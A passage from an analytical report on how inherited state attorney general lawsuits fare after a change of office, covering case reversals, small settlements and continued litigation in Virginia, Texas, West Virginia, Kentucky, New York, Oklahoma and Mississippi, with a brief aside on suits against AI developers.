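Virginia has the fullest recent record of a cross-party handover. Democrat Jay Jones succeeded Republican Jason Miyares as attorney general on January 17, 2026, and ordered a 30-day review of all the office's litigation, according to WTVR's *Virginia AG Jay Jones launches sweeping legal actions* (2026). The office's *DAY 1 RECAP* says the review was meant to determine which cases served Virginians and which actions tied to the Trump administration the state should challenge or leave.

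The quickest reversal concerned the Virginia Dream Act of 2020, which lets undocumented immigrants who attended Virginia high schools pay in-state college tuition. The US Justice Department sued to overturn it on December 29, 2025, after Miyares had lost the election. A day later, Miyares joined the department in asking the court to declare the law invalid. Jones moved to withdraw from that joint request within days of taking office, according to WTOP's *Virginia’s new AG Jones fights DOJ on in-state tuition for immigrant students* (2026).

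On October 5, 2026, a federal court ruled for the state, according to *Attorney General Jones Secures Major Legal Victory Upholding Virginia’s In-State Tuition Law* from the Virginia Attorney General's Office, though the judge expected an appeal. Miyares, like Foti, had acted in the last weeks of his term, and his successor, like Caldwell, quickly undid the action.

Jones also reversed the state's position on the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a carbon market in which power plants in several states must pay for their emissions. A county judge had ruled in November 2024 that Governor Glenn Youngkin's administration took Virginia out of the market illegally. Miyares appealed in March 2025, and the ruling was on hold until the appeal ended. Inside Climate News' *Virginia Attorney General Takes Steps to Rejoin the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative* reports that Jones and the environmental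 groups on the other side jointly asked the court to pause the appeal. By March 5, 2026, the state had withdrawn it.

The change of attorney general only partly explains why the appeal was dropped. The Climate Litigation Database records that the new governor, Abigail Spanberger, also wanted to return to the carbon market, and that new budget legislation required it. Miyares's appeal had defended state agencies whose policy had now changed, so almost any attorney general would have struggled to justify continuing it.

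In a third dispute, Jones returned Virginia to a multistate suit over an EPA rule on major industrial polluters. News From The States, citing Jones's office, reports that Miyares had withdrawn the state from the suit in 2024.

The Virginia Attorney General's Office treated companies quite differently. Its *30 Days of Action* lists $17.85 million in settlements with the drug makers Lannett and Bausch over alleged price-fixing of generic drugs. Its *100 Days of Action* adds a jury verdict against Live Nation and Ticketmaster for breaking antitrust laws. Virginia had joined the Live Nation suit in May 2024, under Miyares, so Jones carried an inherited case against a large company through trial.

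Neither list includes a case in which Jones dropped a suit against a company. That is some evidence of continuity, but an office listing its achievements would have little reason to mention a dropped suit. The lists are much better evidence of the reversals, which Jones had promised voters and wanted them to know about.

### Texas and Kansas after the 2026 election

In Texas, the office of outgoing attorney general Ken Paxton, a Republican, had dropped almost two dozen suits between the election and December 1, 2026, according to an interview with the incoming attorney general, Democrat Nathan Johnson, in The Gilmer Mirror's *Attorney General-elect Nathan Johnson says he’ll scrutinize Paxton’s tenure* (2026).

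In one suit, Paxton had tried to shut down Annunciation House, a Catholic charity in El Paso that shelters migrants, accusing it of smuggling and harboring people illegally. He dropped the case after nearly three years, El Paso Matters' *AG Ken Paxton drops Annunciation House lawsuit* (2026) reported within a week of the election. He also dropped suits against the Council on American-Islamic Relations and the Latino voting group Jolt. *Paxton drops lawsuits against providers accused of illegally sending abortion pills* (Rains, 2026) reported that he dropped two suits against health care providers in other states.

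Johnson called these suits "bogus" and said of the timing, "These cases are being dropped right now so that I don't drop them." In his view, Paxton's team wanted to avoid the spectacle of a new attorney general dropping them, and would have kept them if they had merit. Johnson is a political opponent with an obvious interest in this account. Paxton could also have wanted to stop a successor from conceding the state's legal arguments in court, which would be a reason to drop even a strong case. And the state had already dropped a comparable case against an El Paso doctor in 2025, well before the election (DeGuzman, 2026, *Paxton drops suit against Dallas pediatrician over transgender care*).

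Johnson intends to review all of Paxton's remaining suits and has signaled that he won't continue some of the more controversial ones (Klibanoff, Runnels and colleagues, 2026, *Paxton dropping suits as he prepares to leave office*). He also plans to stop defending some Republican-backed state laws (Klibanoff, 2026, *Democrat Nathan Johnson inherits GOP legal machine as Texas AG*).

EconoTimes' *Democrats Win Five GOP-Leaning Attorney General Offices, Shifting Legal Power* (2026), which summarizes a Reuters report, says Johnson will reassess cases about an alleged link between over-the-counter medicines and autism, and about how well vaccines work. Paxton sued the makers of the painkiller Tylenol in 2025 and the vaccine maker Pfizer in 2023, both under the state's law against deceptive marketing. If Johnson drops either suit, a Democrat will have ended a Republican's consumer protection case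 against a major company.

Johnson does not plan to go easier on companies in general. He told the Texas Tribune, in an interview that The Gilmer Mirror carried, that consumer protection and antitrust were among his most urgent priorities and that Paxton had neglected them. Paxton's record is stronger than Johnson suggests, since Texas won $1.4 billion from Meta in 2024 over its use of facial recognition. Johnson has given no sign that he wants to drop such cases.

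In Kansas, Democrat Chris Mann plans to examine the suits that Republican Kris Kobach leaves behind. EconoTimes names only one, which challenges access to the abortion drug mifepristone. That suit is against the federal Food and Drug Administration, which approved the drug, so dropping it would resemble Nessel's withdrawals in Michigan.

Neither Johnson nor Mann has taken office, and both may change their minds after reading the files. A campaign promise to review a case commits them to very little. NPR points out that Democrats who won in closely divided states will face pressure from local businesses and difficult re-election campaigns, which could make them cautious about dropping or starting cases.

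### Party, strength and timing

Cross-party successors, including those in Michigan and Virginia, have mostly reversed suits against the federal government and positions on state laws. But Virginia's price-fixing and ticketing cases against companies continued.

The dropped enforcement cases support a second pattern less firmly. The Amgen suit was filed at the last minute. Ohio's lead paint case had become weak, but it was nearly two years old and had already survived one change of attorney general. Florida's inquiries suffered a serious defeat in court. In all three states the successor came from the predecessor's own party, so a case can end without party disagreement. But three examples cannot show that same-party successors drop company cases more often than other successors do.

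Texas is the hardest state to explain with a rule that predicts a suit's survival from the type of litigation. Its suits against charities, doctors and drug makers are legally enforcement suits, and several were neither new nor filed at the last minute. They are all closely connected to issues that divide the parties, such as abortion, immigration and vaccines. A suit's subject may therefore predict its survival better than its legal category does. If so, a new attorney general would be fairly unlikely to drop a suit against an AI developer as long as both parties supported the law behind it, but more likely to drop it if AI safety became a partisan issue.

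These patterns all come from cases that someone chose to report. A suit makes a good story when an attorney general files it on their last day in office with help from campaign donors. Legal Newsline, which covered the dismissals in Louisiana, Ohio and Rhode Island, belongs to an arm of the US Chamber of Commerce that campaigns against many such suits, so it has a reason to look for failures. Successors publicize the reversals that their voters like.

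The published examples leave out most investigations that lapsed before any suit, so the number of dropped company cases is almost certainly higher, though nobody knows by how much. Even Florida's inquiries might have attracted little attention if Clarkson and Edwards had left quietly.

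## Inherited cases that ended in small settlements

A successor can also end an inherited case by accepting a small payment. This attracts less criticism than dropping the case, because the state receives something and the attorney general can announce a recovery. To judge whether the payment was too small, an outsider has to estimate what the suit was worth.

### The value of a lawsuit

A suit is worth roughly the chance of winning multiplied by the likely award, minus the cost of continuing. Suppose a state has a 40% chance of winning $100 million and would spend $10 million to reach a verdict. The suit is worth $30 million (0.4 × $100 million − $10 million), so a $20 million settlement looks too low. If the chance is 25%, the suit is worth $15 million and the same settlement looks good. At 30%, the suit and the settlement are worth the same.

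Few trial lawyers could say with confidence whether a case has a 25% or a 40% chance of success. An attorney general and a successor could therefore read the same file and disagree in good faith about the odds, so that one would accept a $20 million settlement offer and the other would reject it.

The company makes a similar calculation. If it has a 25% chance of losing $100 million and would spend $10 million on its defense, it should be willing to pay up to $35 million to avoid a trial. Any settlement between $15 million and $35 million leaves both sides better off than a trial would, and they bargain over the amount. A company that thinks the new attorney general doesn't want a trial will offer close to $15 million. So a handover could cost the state as much as $20 million, even if the settlement is better than going to trial.

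The formula also leaves out promises to change a company's conduct, admissions of wrongdoing, and the publicity of a trial. An attorney general may care more about these than about the payment.

### West Virginia's opioid distributors

In 2012 Darrell McGraw, West Virginia's Democratic attorney general, sued Cardinal Health, AmerisourceBergen and a dozen smaller drug distributors. He accused them of shipping far more opioid painkillers to the state than its patients could legitimately need. McGraw lost that November's election to Patrick Morrisey, a Republican, who inherited the suits in January 2013.

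Morrisey had lobbied for a trade association of drug wholesalers that included Cardinal, and his wife, Denise Henry, was a registered lobbyist for Cardinal until mid-2016 (Jacobson, *A closer look at Patrick Morrisey’s family ties to ‘big pharma’*, 2018). Cardinal officials also donated to his 2012 campaign, and the company gave money for his inauguration party, according to West Virginia Record's *WVU law ethics professor*.

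In August 2013 Morrisey announced he had stepped aside from the Cardinal suit. According to the Associated Press' *West Virginia Attorney General Recuses Self from Two Drug Company Suits* (2013), he said that the rules did not require him to do so, but that he wanted to avoid any perception that the office would not pursue the case vigorously. A retired law professor who advised him agreed that he could ethically have taken part. He remained involved in the suit against AmerisourceBergen.

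The Charleston Gazette-Mail was more critical. Its article *Unsealed court filing details drug firm's pain-pill shipments to WV* (Eyre, 2016) cites a report by the state's Lawyer Disciplinary Board that Morrisey did not "permanently screen" himself from the Cardinal case until July 2013, six months after taking office. By then the newspaper had reported on his ties to the company. The board nevertheless dismissed a complaint against him, finding that he had broken no ethics rules and had never had a "substantive" role in the case, according to the Associated Press article *Complaint Against W.Va. Attorney General Dismissed*.

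Morrisey's office continued the suits with the private law firms that McGraw had hired, and in August 2015 it filed a more detailed complaint against Cardinal. According to that complaint, the company had shipped 2.1 million hydrocodone tablets over five years to a single pharmacy in Williamson, a town of 3,100 people. In January 2016 the office also filed a new suit of its own, against McKesson, another of the largest distributors.

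In January 2017 Cardinal agreed to pay $20 million and AmerisourceBergen $16 million, which brought the total from McGraw's suits to about $47 million. Both companies also promised to alert state authorities promptly to suspicious orders from pharmacies. State law already required such reports, but Eyre reported that the pharmacy board had never enforced it. The private lawyers expected to take a third of the money. McKesson settled in May 2019 for $37 million, payable over five years.

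The state's complaint estimated that prescription drug abuse cost West Virginia $700 million a year, so the $73 million from the three companies would cover less than six weeks. Joe Manchin, the Democratic senator whom Morrisey had tried to unseat in 2018, called the McKesson settlement "pennies on the dollar" in WV MetroNews' *State leaders react to $37 million settlement with McKesson* (2019). The Republican governor, Jim Justice, also thought it too low, but said everyone who advised him considered it the best the state could expect. His chief counsel, Brian Abraham, said the state's lawyers were finding it hard to prove causation and damages.

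Morrisey defended the 2017 payments as "record-breaking" drug settlements for the state and said he had stepped away from the McKesson case too, according to WV MetroNews' *Politics has clouded opioid suit settlement talks, Justice says* (2018). Claims Journal (2019) reported that the McKesson payment was the largest any distributor had made to a state in the opioid litigation up to then.

### What the same companies paid later

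The three distributors later paid other governments much more. In 2022 they agreed to pay $400 million to West Virginia's cities and counties, which had sued separately. The Washington State Attorney General's office took the three companies to trial and obtained about $500 million. The Alabama Attorney General's office (2024) announced $220 million from Cardinal and AmerisourceBergen, by then renamed Cencora.

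| Settlement | Companies | Amount | Per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, 2017 | Cardinal, AmerisourceBergen | $36 million | $20 |
| Alabama, 2024 | Cardinal, AmerisourceBergen | $220 million | $44 |
| West Virginia, 2017 and 2019 | All three | $73 million | $41 |
| Washington State, 2022 | All three | About $500 million | $65 |
| West Virginia cities and counties, 2022 | All three | $400 million | $222 |

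The closest comparison is Alabama, which the same two companies paid more than twice as much per resident as they paid West Virginia. West Virginia might have expected to get more than Alabama because it had the highest overdose death rate in the country.

But the Alabama settlement came seven years later. When Cardinal and AmerisourceBergen settled with West Virginia in January 2017, the state's counties were only beginning to sue the distributors. By August 2022, local and tribal governments across the country had filed more than 3,300 opioid suits (Knauth, 2022, *West Virginia cities reach $400 million opioid distributor settlement*). By then the companies had far more to gain from ending the litigation, which nobody could have counted on in 2017. A more patient attorney general might still have waited to see how the county suits developed.

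West Virginia's settlements also covered only the state's own claims, so its cities and counties could still sue. The three companies paid the local governments $400 million and the state $73 million, or about $263 per resident in total. Bob Fitzsimmons, a lawyer for the local governments, said in The Dominion Post's *Counties, cities case against ‘Big 3’ opioid distributors settles for $400M* that they might have received up to $240 million less under the national settlement.

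Rusty Webb, who represented 45 of the cities and counties, credits Morrisey with this result because he rejected the national formula. But the earlier settlements may have weakened the state's position in those talks. Paul Farrell, another lawyer for the local governments, told the West Virginia Record in 2020 that four other attorneys general thought Morrisey had already released the state's claims for $40 million. The proposal then being discussed would have given West Virginia only $24 million over 18 years.

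The city of Huntington and surrounding Cabell County show what could have happened without a settlement. They sued the three distributors in 2017, seeking $2.5 billion, and stayed out of the $400 million agreement. Federal judge David Faber ruled for the companies in 2022 after a ten-week trial. An appeals court reversed his decision in October 2025 and sent the case back. In November 2026 Faber ruled for the companies again, reasoning that the distributors had filled bulk orders for drugs that doctors mostly prescribed in good faith (Jenkins, *Judge rules against Cabell-Huntington again in lawsuit against Big 3 opioid distributors*, 2026). Nine years after suing, the plaintiffs have won nothing from the three companies and plan to appeal.

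These rulings support Abraham's point about causation, though they may make the state's case look weaker than it was. McGraw's suits were in a state court in Boone County, one of the places the shipments had harmed most. The cities and counties were also about to go to trial in a state court when they won their $400 million, only weeks after Faber's first ruling, so the companies evidently still saw a serious risk of losing in state court.

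### Did Morrisey's ties lower the price?

One way to look for favoritism is to compare what the three distributors paid per pill. Cardinal shipped about 241 million opioid pills to West Virginia between 2007 and 2012, so its $20 million settlement comes to roughly 8 cents per pill. AmerisourceBergen paid a little over 20 cents per pill, judging by its approximate share of the state's shipments. McKesson shipped nearly 100 million pills, according to The Washington Post's *West Virginia reaches $37 million opioid settlement with drug shipper McKesson*, and paid about 37 cents per pill.

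The company with the closest ties to Morrisey therefore paid the least per pill. This looks suspicious, but there are other explanations. Cardinal had begun reporting suspicious orders to the state soon after McGraw sued, while AmerisourceBergen had reported none. McKesson settled two years later, when distributors faced many more suits. The number of pills is also a crude measure of fault, because many went to patients with valid prescriptions.

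Other people also had a say in the settlements. Two state agencies had joined the suits as plaintiffs, and in January 2017 they answered to a Democratic governor, Earl Ray Tomblin, who announced the Cardinal and AmerisourceBergen settlements jointly with Morrisey's office. The lawyers McGraw had hired would have earned more from a larger recovery. The state probably settled early and cautiously, for a normal amount at the time, but the available evidence doesn't rule out that a different attorney general would have held out for more.

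### New York's suit against Maurice Greenberg

New York's case against Maurice Greenberg, the former chief executive of the insurer American International Group (AIG), lost far more of its apparent value, though all three attorneys general who handled it were Democrats. Eliot Spitzer sued AIG, Greenberg and the former chief financial officer, Howard Smith, in 2005, accusing them of using sham reinsurance transactions to make AIG's finances look healthier than they were. Andrew Cuomo inherited the case in 2007 and Eric Schneiderman in 2011.

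AIG settled with Spitzer in 2006 for $1.6 billion. The suit against the two executives originally sought more than $5.5 billion in damages. By the time the trial began in September 2016, the state sought only $50 million and a permanent ban on Greenberg running a public company or working in the securities industry, according to Skadden's *Former AIG Chairman Settles Case With New York Attorney General* (2017). The parties went to mediation partway through the trial, and in February 2017 Greenberg agreed to pay $9 million and Smith $900,000, with no ban.

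About 99% of the fall therefore came before the trial. Skadden, a law firm that represented Greenberg, says most of the case was "dismissed or withdrawn" over the years. It also mentions two appeals to New York's highest court, both of which the state won. In 2013 the court found enough evidence that the executives knew about the fraud to justify a trial, as Justia's *People v. Greenberg* (2013) explains. In 2016 it confirmed that the attorney general could seek a ban and the return of money the executives had gained from the fraud.

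Schneiderman made the largest cut in April 2013, when he decided to withdraw the damages claim. His solicitor general, Barbara Underwood, wrote that this would "avoid further delay and expedite the trial" (PropertyCasualty360, 2013). She also said the decision followed a federal judge's approval of a $115 million settlement between the defendants and AIG's investors (Insurance Journal, 2013).

The investors had accepted about 2% of the sum the state was demanding for similar losses. New York would have struggled to persuade a court to award billions more, and Greenberg's lawyers were arguing that federal law barred the claim. Schneiderman therefore probably gave up much less than $5.5 billion. But he had the power to keep litigating, so the court's approval of the investors' settlement does not fully explain the withdrawal.

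The delay hurt the state in other ways. The defendants brought eight appeals before the trial, and Greenberg was 91 when he settled, so a lifetime ban on running a public company meant much less than it would have in 2005.

The remaining drop, from $50 million to $9.9 million, came during the trial and mediation. Greenberg's lawyer, David Boies, said the case "had totally collapsed at trial", according to the Washington Free Beacon's *War of Words Erupts Following Settlement in New York's Case*. Schneiderman emphasized that both men had acknowledged their roles in the transactions. He added, in the New York Attorney General's office's *New York Attorney General Eric T. Schneiderman Announces Settlement* (2017), that Greenberg had given up virtually all his bonuses from the period, counting an earlier federal settlement. Boies replied that Greenberg's statement never described any accounting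 as fraudulent.

Little evidence suggests that either handover caused the fall in value. Cuomo kept the case going for four years, and Schneiderman pursued it for six more. Schneiderman also put Greenberg on the witness stand, which he is unlikely to have done if he only wanted to end the case.

### Kentucky's settlement with Purdue

Kentucky sued Purdue Pharma in October 2007, accusing it of misleading doctors and patients about how addictive its painkiller OxyContin was. Jack Conway, a Democrat, inherited the case when he became attorney general a few months later. He settled it for $24 million on December 22, 2015, about two weeks before another Democrat, Andy Beshear, succeeded him. Purdue agreed to pay half at first and the rest over eight years, without admitting wrongdoing.

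State officials had said the suit could be worth as much as $1 billion. Conway said the case was "still facing significant legal issues", according to TribLive. The Kentucky Supreme Court was deciding whether Purdue had missed a deadline to dispute the facts, and a ruling for the state would have greatly strengthened its case. Settling before such a ruling can be reasonable, because the settlement amount can already reflect the state's chance of winning it.

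The timing raised suspicion because Beshear's law firm had represented Purdue. The Associated Press (2017) reported that a leading Republican legislator argued Democrats had arranged the settlement to spare Beshear a conflict of interest. Republican governor Matt Bevin called the settlement a "corrupt deal" in 2019, when he was running for re-election against Beshear. Both critics were political opponents, and their accusations don't establish why Conway signed.

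Even without favoritism, the handover gave Conway reasons to settle. If he waited, he would lose control of a case his office had worked on for eight years, and Beshear would get the credit for any recovery. Purdue knew when Conway was leaving, so it could hold back its best offer while the deadline put pressure on him. Beshear's conflict made a settlement more convenient but not necessary, because Beshear could have left the case to his staff, as Morrisey did with Cardinal.

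The amount, about $5.50 per Kentucky resident, was not unusual for an early state settlement with Purdue. West Virginia received roughly the same per resident in 2004, when McGraw settled with the company for $10 million. But in 2025 Kentucky secured another $73 million from Purdue, three times the earlier amount, even though the 2015 settlement had ended most of the state's claims against the company and its owners, the Sackler family (ClayCoNews).

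Kentucky's attorney general's office also agreed to return or destroy its copies of 17 million documents that Purdue had handed over during the case. Those records might have helped Beshear's office investigate other opioid companies. Some of the documents remained under seal at the courthouse and became public in 2019, after the news outlet STAT had spent three years in court, according to UCSF, the university that now hosts them.

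### What a low figure can show

Dividing a settlement by the state's original claim can give an implausibly low estimate of the state's chance of winning. Kentucky settled for $24 million, which is 2.4% of the $1 billion it originally claimed. If $1 billion had been the likely award, accepting $24 million would mean that Conway put the chance of winning below 3%, leaving aside legal costs. A state is unlikely to spend eight years on a case with such poor odds. Conway probably never expected a court to award anything close to $1 billion.

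Later settlements are a better comparison, but they reflect evidence, court rulings and public anger that may not have existed when the earlier attorney general settled. Early suits can also help later plaintiffs win larger settlements. West Virginia's revised complaint, for example, disclosed Cardinal's shipments to individual pharmacies in November 2016, before most of the state's cities and counties had sued.

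Earlier offers would be more informative. If a predecessor had refused $50 million and the successor accepted $20 million, with no bad ruling or loss of evidence in between, changed priorities would be the most likely explanation. Settlement talks are usually confidential, so outsiders rarely learn what a company offered. Kentucky is an exception because Conway disclosed that the state had refused Purdue's offer of $500,000 in 2007. Critics said the settlement he eventually obtained was too small, although it was 48 times that offer.

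## Inherited cases that successors carried on

Oklahoma has been suing poultry companies over a polluted river since 2005. A Democratic attorney general filed the case, and every successor has been a Republican. None of them dropped it, but they put very different amounts of work into it. A case can stay open for years while the office does almost nothing. Staffing, the motions an office files and the remedies it requests are better signs of whether a successor is pursuing a case than the fact that it is still open.

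### Oklahoma's suit against the poultry companies

Farmers in the hills where Oklahoma meets Arkansas raise chickens and turkeys under contract for companies such as Tyson Foods and Cargill. The birds' litter, a mix of manure and bedding, fertilizes nearby fields. Rain washes phosphorus from the litter into the Illinois River and a lake downstream, where it feeds algae. Drew Edmondson, a Democrat, sued the companies in federal court in 2005. The companies said the farmers were independent contractors, so the state had to prove the companies were responsible for what happened to the litter.

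Edmondson's Environmental Protection Unit had four lawyers and a criminal investigator, according to NPR's *In Oklahoma, Critics Say Pruitt Stalled Pollution Case After Taking Industry Funds* (2018). Motley Rice, a South Carolina firm known for tobacco and asbestos suits, led the state's legal team. Gates (2026) reports in *Will Oklahoma Ever Settle Its Chickensh\*t Lawsuit?* that the private lawyers worked for a share of the recovery, up to 50%.

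The state lost its claim for damages before the trial because Judge Gregory Frizzell ruled in 2009 that the Cherokee Nation, which also claims rights in the water, had to be a party to that claim. Oklahoma could still ask for a cleanup, limits on spreading litter, and civil penalties. The trial took 52 days over five months and ended in February 2010. Frizzell, who was deciding the case without a jury, did not rule for almost 13 years.

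| Attorney general | In office | What happened in the case |
|---|---|---|
| Drew Edmondson (D) | Until January 2011 | Sued in 2005; went to trial in 2009 |
| Scott Pruitt (R) | 2011–2017 | No ruling |
| Mike Hunter (R) | 2017–2021 | No ruling |
| John O'Connor (R) | 2021–2023 | No ruling |
| Gentner Drummond (R) | Since January 2023 | Won on liability in 2023 and on remedies in 2025; tried to replace the judgment with a settlement in 2026 |
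| Jon Echols (R) | From January 2027 | Due to inherit the case |

### What Pruitt did and did not do

After winning the election in November 2010, Pruitt said he would review whether the state should continue the case. Edmondson replied that towns, landowners, tribes or canoe operators could take it over if the state dropped it, Insurance Journal reported. This was optimistic, because anyone else would probably have had to start again. Frizzell had already refused to let the Cherokee Nation join because it had asked only 19 days before the trial.

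Pruitt had reasons to want the case to end. KGOU (2017) verified that poultry executives and lawyers at the companies' law firms had given his campaign at least $40,000. David Page, a private lawyer representing the state, told NPR that he raised the case with Pruitt in a restaurant soon after the election. Page said Pruitt answered that he didn't believe in using lawsuits to change public policy. Pruitt later told The Oklahoman, "It was a case we inherited."

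Yet Pruitt never withdrew the case. The state and the companies could have ended it together without Frizzell's permission. Pruitt didn't have to do anything to leave the case in place, while ending it would have meant publicly giving up a case that the state had already tried and that donors to his campaign wanted to end.

Pruitt did reduce the office's capacity for this kind of work. He closed the Environmental Protection Unit, merging it with the consumer protection unit, and created a Federalism Unit to challenge the federal government. He told a US senator that a standalone environmental unit was inefficient. In 2013 he also extended a water quality agreement with Arkansas, suspending a strict standard for the river during three years of further study. Ed Fite, who ran the state's scenic rivers commission, defended the agreement as a practical way to avoid possible litigation. Kelly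 Hunter Foster, who had led the environmental unit under Edmondson, thought it undid years of work.

Critics also blame Pruitt for not pressing Frizzell to rule. Edmondson said he would have thought of something, perhaps "a motion to wake up". But lawyers have good reason to hesitate before irritating a judge who is about to decide their case, and Frizzell said in 2018 that only the case's complexity had delayed him. Pruitt's donors may explain why he did so little, but the delay continued for another six years after he left, under Hunter and O'Connor, which his donors can't explain.

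Food Safety News' *EPA nominee had little to do with 'busload of lawyers' case* (2017) defends Pruitt on different grounds, arguing that the 2009 ruling against damages had settled the outcome before he was elected. That ruling removed most of the money at stake, but the claim Pruitt inherited was still worth pursuing. The state was still seeking a cleanup and limits on litter, and Frizzell eventually ordered both on terms so demanding that the companies have spent the past year trying to escape them.

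The long wait for a ruling created problems for the state. The poultry companies argued that Frizzell could not order a cleanup based on evidence about the river that was more than a decade old, and he had to hold a six-day hearing to update it. In 2021, while the case was pending, Oklahoma's highest court threw out the state's opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson and narrowed the law of public nuisance. The companies then cited that decision in their defense. Frizzell rejected both arguments, but an appeals court may disagree. Nobody can say whether a more insistent attorney general would have obtained a ruling sooner.

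### Drummond's victory and the attempts to undo it

Drummond took office on January 9, 2023, and entered an appearance in the case four days later. Frizzell ruled for the state on January 18, holding the companies liable for nuisance, trespass and violations of state pollution laws. The opinion runs to more than 200 pages, so he must have written most of it before Drummond arrived. Drummond called it "a great and historic day", but the statement from the Oklahoma Attorney General's Office (2023) also credited the industry with improving its waste disposal.

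Frizzell told the parties to negotiate a remedy. After mediation failed, Drummond's office asked for limits on litter, a large civil penalty, and a court-appointed special master to oversee a cleanup for 30 years. In November 2025 Governor Kevin Stitt, a fellow Republican who opposed the suit, tried to intervene. Drummond asked the judge to refuse and to issue a final ruling, according to Investigate Midwest's *Oklahoma officials clash over Tyson pollution case* (2025). Drummond's office pursued the case vigorously in its staffing, its motions and the remedies it sought.

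The judgment of December 19, 2025 gave the state nearly everything it sought except large penalties. The companies must pay for the master and the cleanup for at least 30 years, starting with a $10 million deposit. They must also keep litter off fields that already contain too much phosphorus. The penalties came to only $420,000, although the state had requested $74 million according to Gates, or $100 million according to Law360. Frizzell later attributed the amount largely to the state agriculture department's "lousy" records, which documented violations on only a few parcels.

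Drummond's office called for a settlement the same day, in *Drummond renews call for poultry litter settlement* (2025). It soon agreed that the companies did not have to pay while they appealed, which put the cleanup on hold. By February 2026 it had settled with four of the six companies, on condition that Frizzell vacate, or cancel, his judgment.

In April, Frizzell refused to wipe out the judgment. Under a 1994 US Supreme Court decision, a settlement does not normally justify doing so. He wrote that by not settling earlier the parties had apparently "roll[ed] the dice" and now wanted to erase the result, according to Southwest Ledger's *Judge shoots down agreements in poultry lawsuit*. A lawyer for George's, one of the companies, had told him that it was close to settling with the state before the judgment.

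In July all six companies joined a new agreement, which Drummond's office valued at nearly $44 million. The state and the companies filed a joint motion, *State of Oklahoma ex rel. Gentner Drummond v. Cal-Maine Foods, Inc* (2026), asking the federal appeals court to vacate the judgment. They attacked the "inquisitorial special-master regime", although the state had asked for a special master.

| | Judgment of December 2025 | Settlement of July 2026 |
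|---|---|---|
| Length | At least 30 years, with possible early release after 10 | 7 years |
| Money | Open-ended cleanup costs and $420,000 in penalties | $41.7 million for state waterways and lawyers' fees |
| Oversight | Master who reports violations to the court | Private arbitrator for most disputes |
| Where the litter limits apply | Illinois River watershed | That watershed and other sensitive ones in Oklahoma |

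The settlement would bring money at once, protect more rivers, and remove the risk that an appeals court overturns everything, but the state would give up a much longer cleanup that it had already won. In August, the appeals court declined to decide the matter itself. It froze the judgment and asked Frizzell to reconsider, since every company had now signed. Wheeler (2026) reported in *Federal judge stands by ruling in Oklahoma poultry pollution lawsuit* that he refused again on November 18, 2026. According to Focal News' *Federal Judge Blocks $44 Million Poultry Pollution Settlement Over Illinois River Watershed* (2026), he found that the agreement lacked clear funding mechanisms, adequate oversight and long-term protection against pollution.

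Politics probably contributed to Drummond's reversal. He was running for governor, and farm groups had protested loudly against the judgment. Tyson had announced that it would not renew its contracts with farmers in the watershed, according to Axios' *Judge rejects Oklahoma, poultry company settlements* (2026). Gates, an environmental lawyer who is critical of the suit, says the small penalties also disappointed the state's private lawyers. Half of the $420,000 in penalties would be $210,000, whereas half of the settlement fund would be about $20.8 million. But the judgment had left open a separate award of legal fees, so the lawyers might have received more than $210,000 without settling.

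Drummond's effort therefore began and ended within one term. The decision to abandon the judgment was unrelated to a change of attorney general, and a comparison of attorneys general by party would miss it.

### Mississippi's suits against drug and talc makers

Mississippi is a cleaner test of how a change of party affects enforcement. Jim Hood, a Democrat, was attorney general for 16 years and was known for suing large companies with the help of private law firms. He ran for governor in 2019 and lost. Lynn Fitch took over in January 2020 as the first Republican in the office in more than a century.

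Hood had sued Johnson & Johnson in 2014, accusing the company of failing to warn women that its talcum powder might cause ovarian cancer. The suit used the state's consumer protection law, which allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each violation. When Fitch took office, the company was asking the Mississippi Supreme Court to end the case, arguing that federal regulation of cosmetics barred the state's claim.

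Fitch's office kept defending the suit and won in April 2021, in *Johnson & Johnson v. Fitch*. Later that year, the US Supreme Court declined to hear the company's appeal. By then Johnson & Johnson had moved its talc liabilities into a subsidiary, which filed for bankruptcy and asked the bankruptcy court to halt Mississippi's suit. Fitch's office opposed the request, which is good evidence of continued effort, because an attorney general who wanted the case to end quietly could have accepted the pause. The bankruptcy judge sided with the company in 2022.

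The second case is weaker evidence. Hood sued Purdue Pharma, Johnson & Johnson and other opioid makers in December 2015, when few states had done so. In 2021 Fitch accepted Mississippi's share of a national settlement with Johnson & Johnson and three drug distributors. By then attorneys general of both parties were suing the industry, and other states had negotiated most of the terms. Fitch needed little determination to continue, and she would have had to explain herself to voters if she had turned down the money.

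Fitch could also have personally favored these cases. Both concern health and ordinary consumers, and neither divides the parties as climate change or abortion does. They show that a Republican can vigorously pursue a Democrat's case against a company, but not that Fitch would keep a case her party disliked.

### New York's suit against ExxonMobil

New York's climate case against ExxonMobil had three attorneys general in less than a year, all Democrats. Eric Schneiderman began investigating in November 2015 and resigned in May 2018 after several women accused him of physical abuse. Barbara Underwood, his solicitor general, replaced him but did not run for a full term. She sued ExxonMobil that October, and Letitia James inherited the suit in January 2019.

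The case was about what ExxonMobil had told investors, not who caused climate change. The company said it included a price on carbon emissions in its planning to account for the cost of future climate regulation. New York alleged that the company often used lower figures internally than it described publicly, which made some investments look safer than they were. The state's expert estimated the harm to shareholders at $476 million to $1.6 billion.

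James took the case to trial in October 2019, less than ten months after her term began. On the last day of trial, her office dropped two fraud claims and kept two that did not require proof of intent to deceive. In December, Justice Barry Ostrager ruled for ExxonMobil on both remaining claims, finding that the state had not proved that the company misled a reasonable investor about anything important.

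The office lost despite a serious effort. It put on a full trial and asked for a large sum. It had dropped the two claims, but the remaining ones were easier to prove and could still have led to a large award. The result mainly suggests that the evidence was weaker than three attorneys general had believed. A successor who had settled early might have obtained more for the state, but critics would probably have accused that successor of settling for too little.

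Louisiana sued Amgen on its attorney general's last day in office, and the next attorney general soon dropped the suit. Underwood also filed late in her term, but her state had already been investigating for almost three years and had collected millions of pages of documents. A successor can more easily trust a late suit when the investigative work is already done.

### Why the cases survived

The best-supported explanation for why these successors carried on is the stage each case had reached, though this mattered in a different way in each state. In Oklahoma the trial was over, so Pruitt could let the case continue by doing nothing. In Mississippi the company had appealed, and Fitch's office had to respond or risk losing. In New York a trial was months away. Each successor could have ended the case only by taking a visible step or allowing a visible defeat.

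A court that already has the case can also help keep it alive, but its power to do so depends heavily on whether it has issued a judgment. Before the judgment, in 2011, Frizzell could not have stopped Pruitt and the companies from agreeing to end the suit. In 2026 he twice stopped Drummond and the companies from replacing the judgment with a settlement. The appeals court may still overrule him, and it has put the cleanup order on hold, but for now he is the main reason the order still exists.

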